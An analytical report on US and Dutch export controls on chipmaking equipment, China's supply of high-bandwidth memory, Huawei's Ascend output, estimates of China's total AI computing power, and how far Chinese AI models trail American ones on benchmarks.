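The larger figure is plausible. At $73 million each, the 89 immersion machines that China imported in 2025 would have cost about $6.5 billion. Servicing brings the total to $7.5–8 billion, and dry machines for the five named companies could account for the rest.

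ASML's actual loss would probably be smaller. Because it expects a shortage of lithography machines, it could sell some of the immersion machines elsewhere or use the factory space for something else. Companies such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron may suffer more, since Hindustan Times says they earn an even larger share of their revenue in China than ASML does. The newspaper also argues that Chinese sales help pay for the research that keeps these companies ahead of Chinese rivals.

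### Do controls make China build its own machines faster?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, but purchases of Chinese equipment have indeed grown quickly during the years of export controls:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese spending with five leading foreign toolmakers | $23 billion (2022) | $38 billion (2024) |
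| Part of that spending by state-owned companies | $9.5 billion (2022) | $26.2 billion (2024) |
| Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market, according to Bernstein | under 10% (2021) | over 25% (2026) |

Foreign and Chinese toolmakers both sold more. Their Chinese customers were expanding and stocking up at the same time, so they did not have to choose between imported and domestic machines.

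After each round of export restrictions, Chinese chipmakers chose from the machines still for sale. When the Dutch restrictions of 2023 cut off the newest immersion models, chipmakers nearly tripled their orders for the NXT:1980i, so the partial ban moved a lot of money to another ASML machine. A ban on all immersion machines would leave them no such alternative, and might therefore help Aishengna much more than earlier rounds did.

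Controls probably help Chinese toolmakers most by giving them customers who will put up with a poor machine while it is being improved. Demand for SMEE's early machines was weak, and SMIC agreed to test a Chinese immersion machine only after it had lost access to ASML's newer ones.

Other evidence suggests that Chinese toolmakers' progress depends more on how hard a machine is to build than on export controls. China has never been able to buy an EUV machine, and Chinese toolmakers have still not made a working chip with one of their own. Their market share is much higher in etching and deposition than in lithography, although Chinese companies could still buy all three kinds of machine from abroad for many factories. A ban gives China a strong reason to build its own lithography machines, but its toolmakers would still need the mirrors, lenses and experience to do so.

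It is hard to tell what China would have done without controls:

- China wanted its own chip industry long before the recent rounds. SMEE, for example, dates from 2002.
- The US government chose when to act partly by watching China's progress. If Chinese toolmakers improve after a new rule, they may have been improving already, and that may be why the rule appeared.
- Chinese chipmakers were building many new factories in these years, which raised sales for every toolmaker.
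- Beijing introduced policies of its own, including the domestic equipment quota for new capacity.

It is hard to tell how much of China's effort is a reaction to export controls, because there is no similar country with the same ambitions and no controls to compare it with. The timing of announcements is also inconclusive. Shanghai founded Aishengna in August 2023, less than two months after the Dutch published their first immersion rules, which fits a reaction to the controls. But a state-owned company with billions of yuan in capital may have been in preparation for much longer.

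The MATCH Act would cut off parts to Chinese toolmakers to try to avoid speeding up their progress. Supplier delays already hurt Aishengna's output, and many of its components come from Japan. If Japan enforced a ban on parts, Aishengna's production could fall even as demand rose. China would then have to replace the component makers as well, which would take longer but leave it less exposed to the next ban.

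The bill would probably leave China with fewer working immersion machines until about 2030. It would also give Chinese toolmakers more customers and more state support. After that, it could help or hurt China, depending on how quickly Aishengna's machines improved. Aishengna would benefit most if the ban stopped machine sales but some parts still reached China.

### How could China retaliate?

China's most powerful response would be to restrict raw material exports again. It is the main producer of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their export rules for immersion machines, China announced that exporting either metal would require a licence. It banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024, the day after BIS extended its controls to HBM and more equipment. China suspended that ban in late 2025 as relations improved.

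Rare earths gave China more leverage in 2025. According to Amuse on X, the US suspended its Affiliates Rule in return for a package that included China suspending its new rare earth controls and issuing general licences for several other minerals. Beijing therefore has a recent precedent for using material controls to win a concession on chip controls. The episode did not harm ASML, so the pressure would come mainly from other industries.

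The 2025 package also restored trade from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China had blocked exports from those plants after the Dutch government took control of the company. Nexperia's chips are cheap and simple, but carmakers depend on them. China could similarly block exports of 28 nm chips, although it would lose export income and give its customers a reason to find other suppliers.

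ASML would also have a legal problem. According to IO+, China adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML had promised to maintain a machine at SMIC and BIS refused a licence, ASML would have to break either American rules or its contract. Chinese authorities could target its employees and repair centre in China.

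The decrees could make ASML more cautious about signing long service contracts, which would hurt Chinese chipmakers too. They are unlikely to make ASML defy the United States, because the company cannot build its machines without American parts. China may gain more from threatening penalties than from imposing them, because the threat gives the Dutch government another reason to oppose the bill.

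## How much AI computing power does China have, and what limits it?

Chinese companies have access to AI computing power equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the most detailed public estimate. That is about a seventh of the world's total, and more than a third of that Chinese computing power is in data centres outside China. Chinese factories add far less computing power each year than Nvidia does, mainly because they can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Lithography is a less immediate limit, but it restricts both memory production and the performance of each chip.

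### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei doesn't publish its output, so Epoch AI estimated how much of each kind of memory Huawei can get and how many chips that would supply.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
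| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

(The last column counts each 950 as 0.5 H100-equivalents and each 910C as 0.77, the rate ChinaTalk's figures imply. It adds up to slightly less than Epoch AI's own total of 880,000.)

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the model. Epoch AI estimated them from the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, by treating unusual increases as sales of smuggled HBM at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. But if Huawei had received no smuggled HBM in either year, its 2026 output would be only about 230,000 chips lower.

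The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. Fedasiuk and Torres cite a target of 1.6 million logic dies, which is harder to reconcile with the total because it would make only 800,000 chips at two dies per chip. That target may come from an older plan.

Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. It makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and each is worth about 6.6 times as much:

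3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Huawei's output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, it reaches only 6%.

Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, which together have the computing power of about 295 Nvidia H100s, while a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips has that of about 180. Huawei's next system will link 8,192 chips, but they won't all be able to exchange data at full speed at once, so performance will depend heavily on how well software keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Bigger systems can help Huawei's customers get more out of the chips they have, but don't increase the number of chips.

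### The foreign stockpile

Much of Huawei's recent output contained foreign parts. It used a shell company called Sophgo to obtain more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million 910C chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that China also acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so that is enough for about 1.6 million chips.

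Export controls were slow to stop the purchases of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The US announced its HBM rule on 2 December 2024 but did not require compliance with parts of it until 31 December, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China that December, by Patel and colleagues' count.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The 910C chips that depend on the stockpile and on earlier smuggling provide more than a third of Huawei's computing power this year, so Huawei needs Chinese memory production to increase greatly in 2027 just to avoid a decline.

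### Why can't China make more HBM?

China makes plenty of ordinary memory. CXMT should reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but only about 9% of those will go to high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

To turn ordinary memory dies into HBM, a factory etches tiny holes through them, fills the holes with copper, thins the dies and stacks them. One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of eight layers has a 95% chance of being good and properly connected, the share of working stacks is:

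0.95^8 ≈ 66%

At a 99% yield per layer, the yield for the whole stack would be 92%. CXMT is still early in this learning process, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that it had not yet installed the equipment to convert its ordinary lines. They thought well-designed sanctions could greatly slow the conversion, but noted that CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools and could still buy advanced hole-making equipment from Japanese suppliers.

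Epoch AI models what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. Using SemiAnalysis estimates, it assumes that CXMT's HBM production grows from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers take more. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller memory maker, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei, and that finished chips appear five months after production starts on the memory wafers.

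On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. Huawei's output would be around 1% of Nvidia's or less from 2026 to 2028. These estimates are very uncertain, but Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's even at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

The 1% figure leaves out chips like the 950PR, which China can probably make with its own non-HBM memory. If they are included, Chinese memory supports about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Because the 950PR moves data slowly, Huawei sells it for "prefill", the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer. Huawei's published roadmap doesn't include another chip without HBM before 2030,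 but the company could change that if HBM stayed scarce.

Smuggling would not close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. That much HBM would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

Chinese production could matter much more by 2030. In an optimistic scenario, China would make 2 million memory wafers a month by then and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be roughly half to three-quarters of Nvidia's output in 2026, but only 12–18% of its projected output in 2028.

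### Breaking down the gap

Epoch AI divides the gap into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the amount of computation it gets from each gigabyte. For chips that use only Chinese HBM, the gaps are:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 99

Huawei's shortage of HBM is by far the larger part of the problem. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei. By 2028 CXMT and XMC should be making more HBM with better yields, which should narrow the gap to 11 times. But Nvidia's new chips will do much more arithmetic with each gigabyte. Its current B300 already does nearly seven times as many 4-bit operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950, and the gap between the two companies' best chips should reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

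The picture looks better for Huawei if memory bandwidth is the measure, because Nvidia's bandwidth has improved more slowly than its arithmetic:

2026: 73 × 0.96 ≈ 70

2028: 11 × 2.9 ≈ 32

By this measure, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. This measure is probably fairer for generating text. Arithmetic is the better measure for training, although memory matters there too.

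The 2028 figure for arithmetic depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in the Rubin Ultra, which is unfinished. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB per chip, but early reports put it at 1 TB. At 1 TB, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips. The ninefold gap in computation per gigabyte would then fall to about 2.3-fold, and the total gap to about 25-fold, assuming Nvidia made only Rubin Ultras. At 192 GB, the lowest figure reported, the total gap would rise to about 130-fold.

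### Memory or lithography?

Work by Patel and colleagues is evidence that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not SMIC's capacity, limits production of Huawei's Ascend chips. They estimated that SMIC and TSMC had supplied enough logic dies for far more chips than Huawei could finish in 2025. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose China had unlimited HBM and SMIC used all of its estimated 45,000 advanced wafers a month for Ascend 950s. Using the earlier range of 53 to 101 good dies per wafer:

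45,000 × 12 × 53 / 2 × 0.5 ≈ 7 million H100-equivalents a year

45,000 × 12 × 101 / 2 × 0.5 ≈ 14 million H100-equivalents a year

Even if SMIC's real capacity is only 20,000 wafers a month, that would be enough for 3 to 6 million AI chips, several times Huawei's actual output. SMIC could not give Huawei every wafer, since it also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips, but a fraction of the wafers would be enough to match that output.

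China's requests in negotiations also suggest that memory is its immediate problem. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators asked the US to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. They may have asked for HBM because they thought the US was most likely to concede it.

But the same calculation shows that lithography is the next limit. Even with unlimited memory, SMIC's whole advanced capacity would produce less computing power than Nvidia does in 2026. If SMIC could print transistors as densely as TSMC, each wafer would provide roughly twice as much computing power. Huawei could get more computation from each gigabyte of HBM by adding more logic to each chip, but it would need more of SMIC's wafers.

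Lithography affects memory too, because without EUV it is harder for CXMT to fit more data on each die. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from lithography and how much from CXMT's late start in stacking.

Packaging is less of a problem now because China has a large and experienced packaging industry. It could become more of a problem around 2028, when Huawei's roadmap relies on much larger packages to raise performance, because a single packaging failure would then waste more logic and memory.

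### Why do the estimates differ?

For 2026, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast enough Chinese HBM for 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs, similar to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs. Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips is much higher because it includes chips that use stockpiled, smuggled or non-HBM memory. The two HBM estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for its memory figures.

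Estimates of past production also disagree. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped that year, including those with TSMC dies. They think others' similar figure of 200,000 Huawei chips was far too low.

The Center for Technology and Statecraft's forecast for China, about a tenth of US output, is higher than Epoch AI's 1% because it treats lithography as the only limit and ignores the memory shortage.

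### Why are Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong?

For years, Nvidia was China's main legal source of AI chips. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese buyers legally acquired foreign chips equivalent to about 460,000 H100s, nearly all from Nvidia. About half of that total came from 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic performance but excellent memory bandwidth. According to ChinaTalk, it may be better than an H100 at running models, in which case the total greatly understates how useful these chips are to Chinese users.

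In January 2026 the US began to consider licences for the more powerful H200. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the chips faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the US. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

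Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries of the H200 were still negligible in July. The first significant deliveries came in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence allowed up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

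CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 has the same rated arithmetic performance as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or two-thirds of what Huawei will make in 2026.

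China's shortage is partly its own government's choice. Chinese companies want the chips badly enough to pay more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for an unofficial server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. But Beijing wants them to use Chinese processors, especially for running models, and seems willing to accept less computing power for now to give Huawei and its competitors a market.

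Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s and similar chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November, without giving a reason, that it had no current plans to ship more.

The $2.4 billion is too little to pay for 600,000 chips, since that would be $4,000 each. At an assumed price of $25,000, it would buy about 96,000. Some of the chips in Hong Kong may have been sold in other quarters or through intermediaries, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

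Weaker Nvidia products could still add a lot of computing power. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules. Even if each had a tenth of an H100's performance, the cards would add more than 300,000 H100-equivalents.

### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought AI chips equivalent to about 452,000 Nvidia H100s into China in 2024 and 2025, nearly as much computing power as China bought legally over a longer period. The plausible range is from about 190,000 to 1.35 million.

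The 2024 figure of 140,000 chips is an estimate by the think tank CNAS. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation 200,000 times, each time with random values from plausible ranges for the unknown quantities. The median result was 312,000 H100-equivalents, up from 240,000 before news emerged of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. That one case raised the estimate by 30%, so there may well be more cases that nobody has found.

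A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest the models were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow into China. The patterns don't prove that anyone smuggled the chips, because a Chinese company could have trained its model on Blackwells in another country.

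Smuggled chips are probably less useful than the same chips bought legally, because Nvidia won't service them. This matters most in large clusters, where parts fail constantly.

### Chips rented abroad

In ChinaTalk's estimate, China's largest single source of AI computing power is foreign data centres, where Chinese companies use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents. The range is 600,000 to 1.8 million because cloud companies don't disclose how much Chinese customers use. Much of this computing power is in Southeast Asia, including a large ByteDance cluster run with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

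*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) suggests that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's AI computing power by more than 60%. ChinaTalk's figures imply an increase of 56%.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. That reason is weak because the chips need fast connections to one another, but the engineers who start the run can be thousands of kilometres away. A reader of the article suggested that Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad are a bigger obstacle, which seems more likely.

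On 19 November 2026 a new US rule took effect that could remove much of this supply. Its purpose, according to BIS (2026), is to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in other countries. A data centre now needs a licence if it provides companies based in China, or their foreign subsidiaries, with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. For H100s working with 8-bit numbers:

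12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

That threshold is tiny compared with a modern AI cluster. A provider can't avoid it by spreading the work over several small sites, because the rule adds up data centres that share computing work, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule also covers chips already installed. Data centres that were serving Chinese customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

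Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt. ByteDance might therefore keep some of its foreign computing capacity for TikTok. US officials would then have to check that it wasn't also using those chips to train language models.

The US government claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of rental. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) questions this, because the rules didn't clearly say so and companies had reason to think renting was legal.

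The rule might reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44–62 billion in 2027, according to a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At about $40,000 per chip and 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that would buy 2.8 to 3.9 million H100-equivalents, at least as much as China's whole present supply. The real number would be lower because part of the revenue comes from networking and other equipment. Kress expects no effect on Nvidia's total revenue because other customers are waiting for the chips. If she is right, the computing power that Chinese companies lose will go to their competitors.

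### China's total and America's

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 190,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed chips. Many of these contain TSMC dies and Samsung memory, so the table overstates how much computing power China can make on its own. The total doesn't include the H200s in Hong Kong or subtract chips that have broken down.

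A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts from the work that Chinese AI models do. It finds that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents to train its models and serve their users. If the average chip is busy only 20% of the time, the total is again 2.8 million:

558,000 / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

This support is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on the 20% figure, which comes partly from conversations with people in the industry. At 10% the result would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

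According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it is equivalent to only about 800,000.

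The US total is uncertain, even though American companies publish so much. ChinaTalk uses a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, and Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the US controls more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. Together, these figures would give the US more than 14 million H100-equivalents. Fourteen million would be about five times China's total if rented chips count as Chinese, and nearly eight times if only chips inside China count.

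The gap is probably growing. Nvidia alone will produce more in 2026 than ChinaTalk's world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, and most of that will go to American companies and their allies. If Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI chips, all Chinese designers together will add about 1.1 million in the same year. Releasing the H200s from Hong Kong would add another 600,000.

### What does electricity add?

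China has far more spare electricity than the United States. It has about 3,400 gigawatts of generating capacity, about two and a half times the American total, and added 370 gigawatts in 2024, according to *The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026). Government policy steers AI training towards western regions such as Inner Mongolia and Gansu, where renewable power is cheap and plentiful.

The AI chips inside China use very little of the country's electricity. Even at 5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent including cooling, which is a high estimate, 1.8 million would draw 9 gigawatts, or about 2% of the generating capacity China added in 2024. Most of that new capacity is solar and wind, which run at full power only part of the time, but it can still supply far more power than the chips need.

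Cheap electricity helps China mainly by making inefficient chips more affordable to run. Chips made with SMIC's older processes use more energy for the same calculation, and Huawei's large systems need many more chips and connections. A Chinese data centre can get the extra power more easily than an American one that is waiting for a grid connection.

A power shortage could also slow the United States. Morgan Stanley forecasts that the country will be 47 gigawatts short by 2028, even after counting reopened nuclear plants and gas turbines built next to data centres. Assuming each H100-equivalent needs 1 kilowatt, the missing power would run about two years of Nvidia's output at the 2026 rate. But American companies could put some of those chips in other countries. They would also have to leave about 80% of their current computing power switched off to fall to China's level.

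## Has scarce computing power held back Chinese AI models?

Scarce computing power has probably set Chinese AI models back by months rather than years. On most tests in 2026, the best Chinese models did about as well as American models released four to eight months earlier, although the United States has at least five times as much AI computing power. Chinese developers made up much of the difference with efficient methods, other people's research, the outputs of American models, and Nvidia chips. By late 2026, American models' outputs and Nvidia chips were becoming harder to get.

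### How far behind are the models?

The leading Chinese start-ups, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) of their main models, so anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed. Researchers therefore often use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between China and the United States.

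Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day, it takes the best open model so far and finds the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. This method favors open models, because one counts as caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months.

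The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

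Both did worse on longer attacks. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a different model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new. The 4–7 month range therefore understates how far behind V4-Pro is. AISI gives these longer tests less weight because it has only a few of them.

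Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, and Chinese developers seem to do so more. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have seen, and put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, twice the average gap Epoch AI found.

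In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena, which prompted the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and CAISI tested K3 together, it was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. CAISI cautions that its estimate of K3's hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

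More recent results also show a gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking in October. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. These tests are too different to show whether the gap widened during the year.

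### What the lag leaves out

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level. If Chinese developers suddenly lost half their chips, the forward-looking gap would change that day, but the backward-looking one would not.

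A benchmark also measures how well a model does a fixed set of tasks, not how many copies of it the owner can run. If two companies have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that company could serve ten times as many customers or run ten times as many copies for research. A company six months behind on benchmarks could therefore be much further behind in its capacity to deploy models and do research.

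### Why does a large hardware gap cost so few months?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much training computation as GPT-5, if Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right.

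Part of the explanation is that the best models improve so quickly. Define effective computing power as the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and assume that it grows twelvefold a year for the leading models. A developer with a tenth as much, growing at the same rate, is then behind by:

log 10 / log 12 ≈ 0.93 years, or 11 months

If effective computing power grew only fourfold a year, the same tenfold gap would put the developer 20 months behind. A short lag therefore partly reflects fast progress and does not show that hardware is unimportant.

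At twelvefold growth a year, a lag of four to eight months is a gap of about 2.3 to 5.2 times, so Chinese developers with a tenth of the hardware must have gained a factor of roughly two to four from other advantages.

Better algorithms may be one way Chinese developers make up for scarce computing power. A developer with few chips has a strong reason to save computation, and DeepSeek has invented methods that other companies now use. But testing new methods takes a lot of computation, and American companies can learn DeepSeek's methods from its papers. Epoch AI doubts that the side with less hardware has an advantage in inventing better algorithms.

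Copying published ideas saves developers the work of discovering them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. But a developer that copies an idea still has to train a new model, which might take three months, and its rivals keep improving in the meantime.

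Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, probably helps most. About 4 billion tokens of text were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Smaller models learn less this way. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%.

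Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold computing gap severalfold but does not close it, which fits the factor of two to four above. Distillation does little to help a developer overtake the model it is copying.

How much distillation Chinese developers do is disputed. In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's performance to its own changes to the model's design.

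Chinese developers have also trained many of their models on Nvidia chips, whether bought, smuggled or rented abroad. Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers, so the results of its Kimi K3 model are poor evidence of what Chinese hardware can do.

### Where should a shortage show?

AI companies use chips for every answer they give users. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, according to the Hindustan Times article *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

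DeepSeek's figures suggest what a missing chip costs. It says each Huawei chip serving its V4.1-Flash model brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for this kind of chip:

$20,000 / $17.60 ≈ 1,140 hours, or 47 days

The real payback time is longer, because no chip is always busy and DeepSeek has other costs. But a company that can earn back a chip's price in months would normally buy as many as it could get. DeepSeek's off-peak price also suggests that it charges more when its chips are busy, which is a mild form of rationing.

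A shortage of computing power should also slow reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage took 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026. Distillation is a poor substitute for reinforcement learning. Huawei's chips may be better suited to reinforcement learning than to initial training, since much of the work is generating answers.

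Scarce computing power may hurt experiments even more. Z.ai and MiniMax spend more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. A developer with ten times the hardware of a rival can test ten ideas at once and keep the best, while the rival has to test them one at a time or guess. Qian says the shortage also makes hiring harder, because researchers in China have less freedom to try new ideas. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

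AI systems that do AI research could make the hardware gap matter more, because a company with more chips can run more copies of a better model to improve the next one. In April, Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The model gap could then widen even if the hardware gap stayed the same.

### Can developers train on Huawei's chips?

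In its first known attempt to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, DeepSeek failed to complete the run and went back to Nvidia for training, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. Training is harder than serving users because thousands of chips must exchange data constantly for weeks, and one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in June 2026.

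DeepSeek has since used Ascend for more and more of its work:

- Huawei says its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the lighter version of the V4 model that DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*.
- In June a Huawei-led team claimed to have refined DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports.
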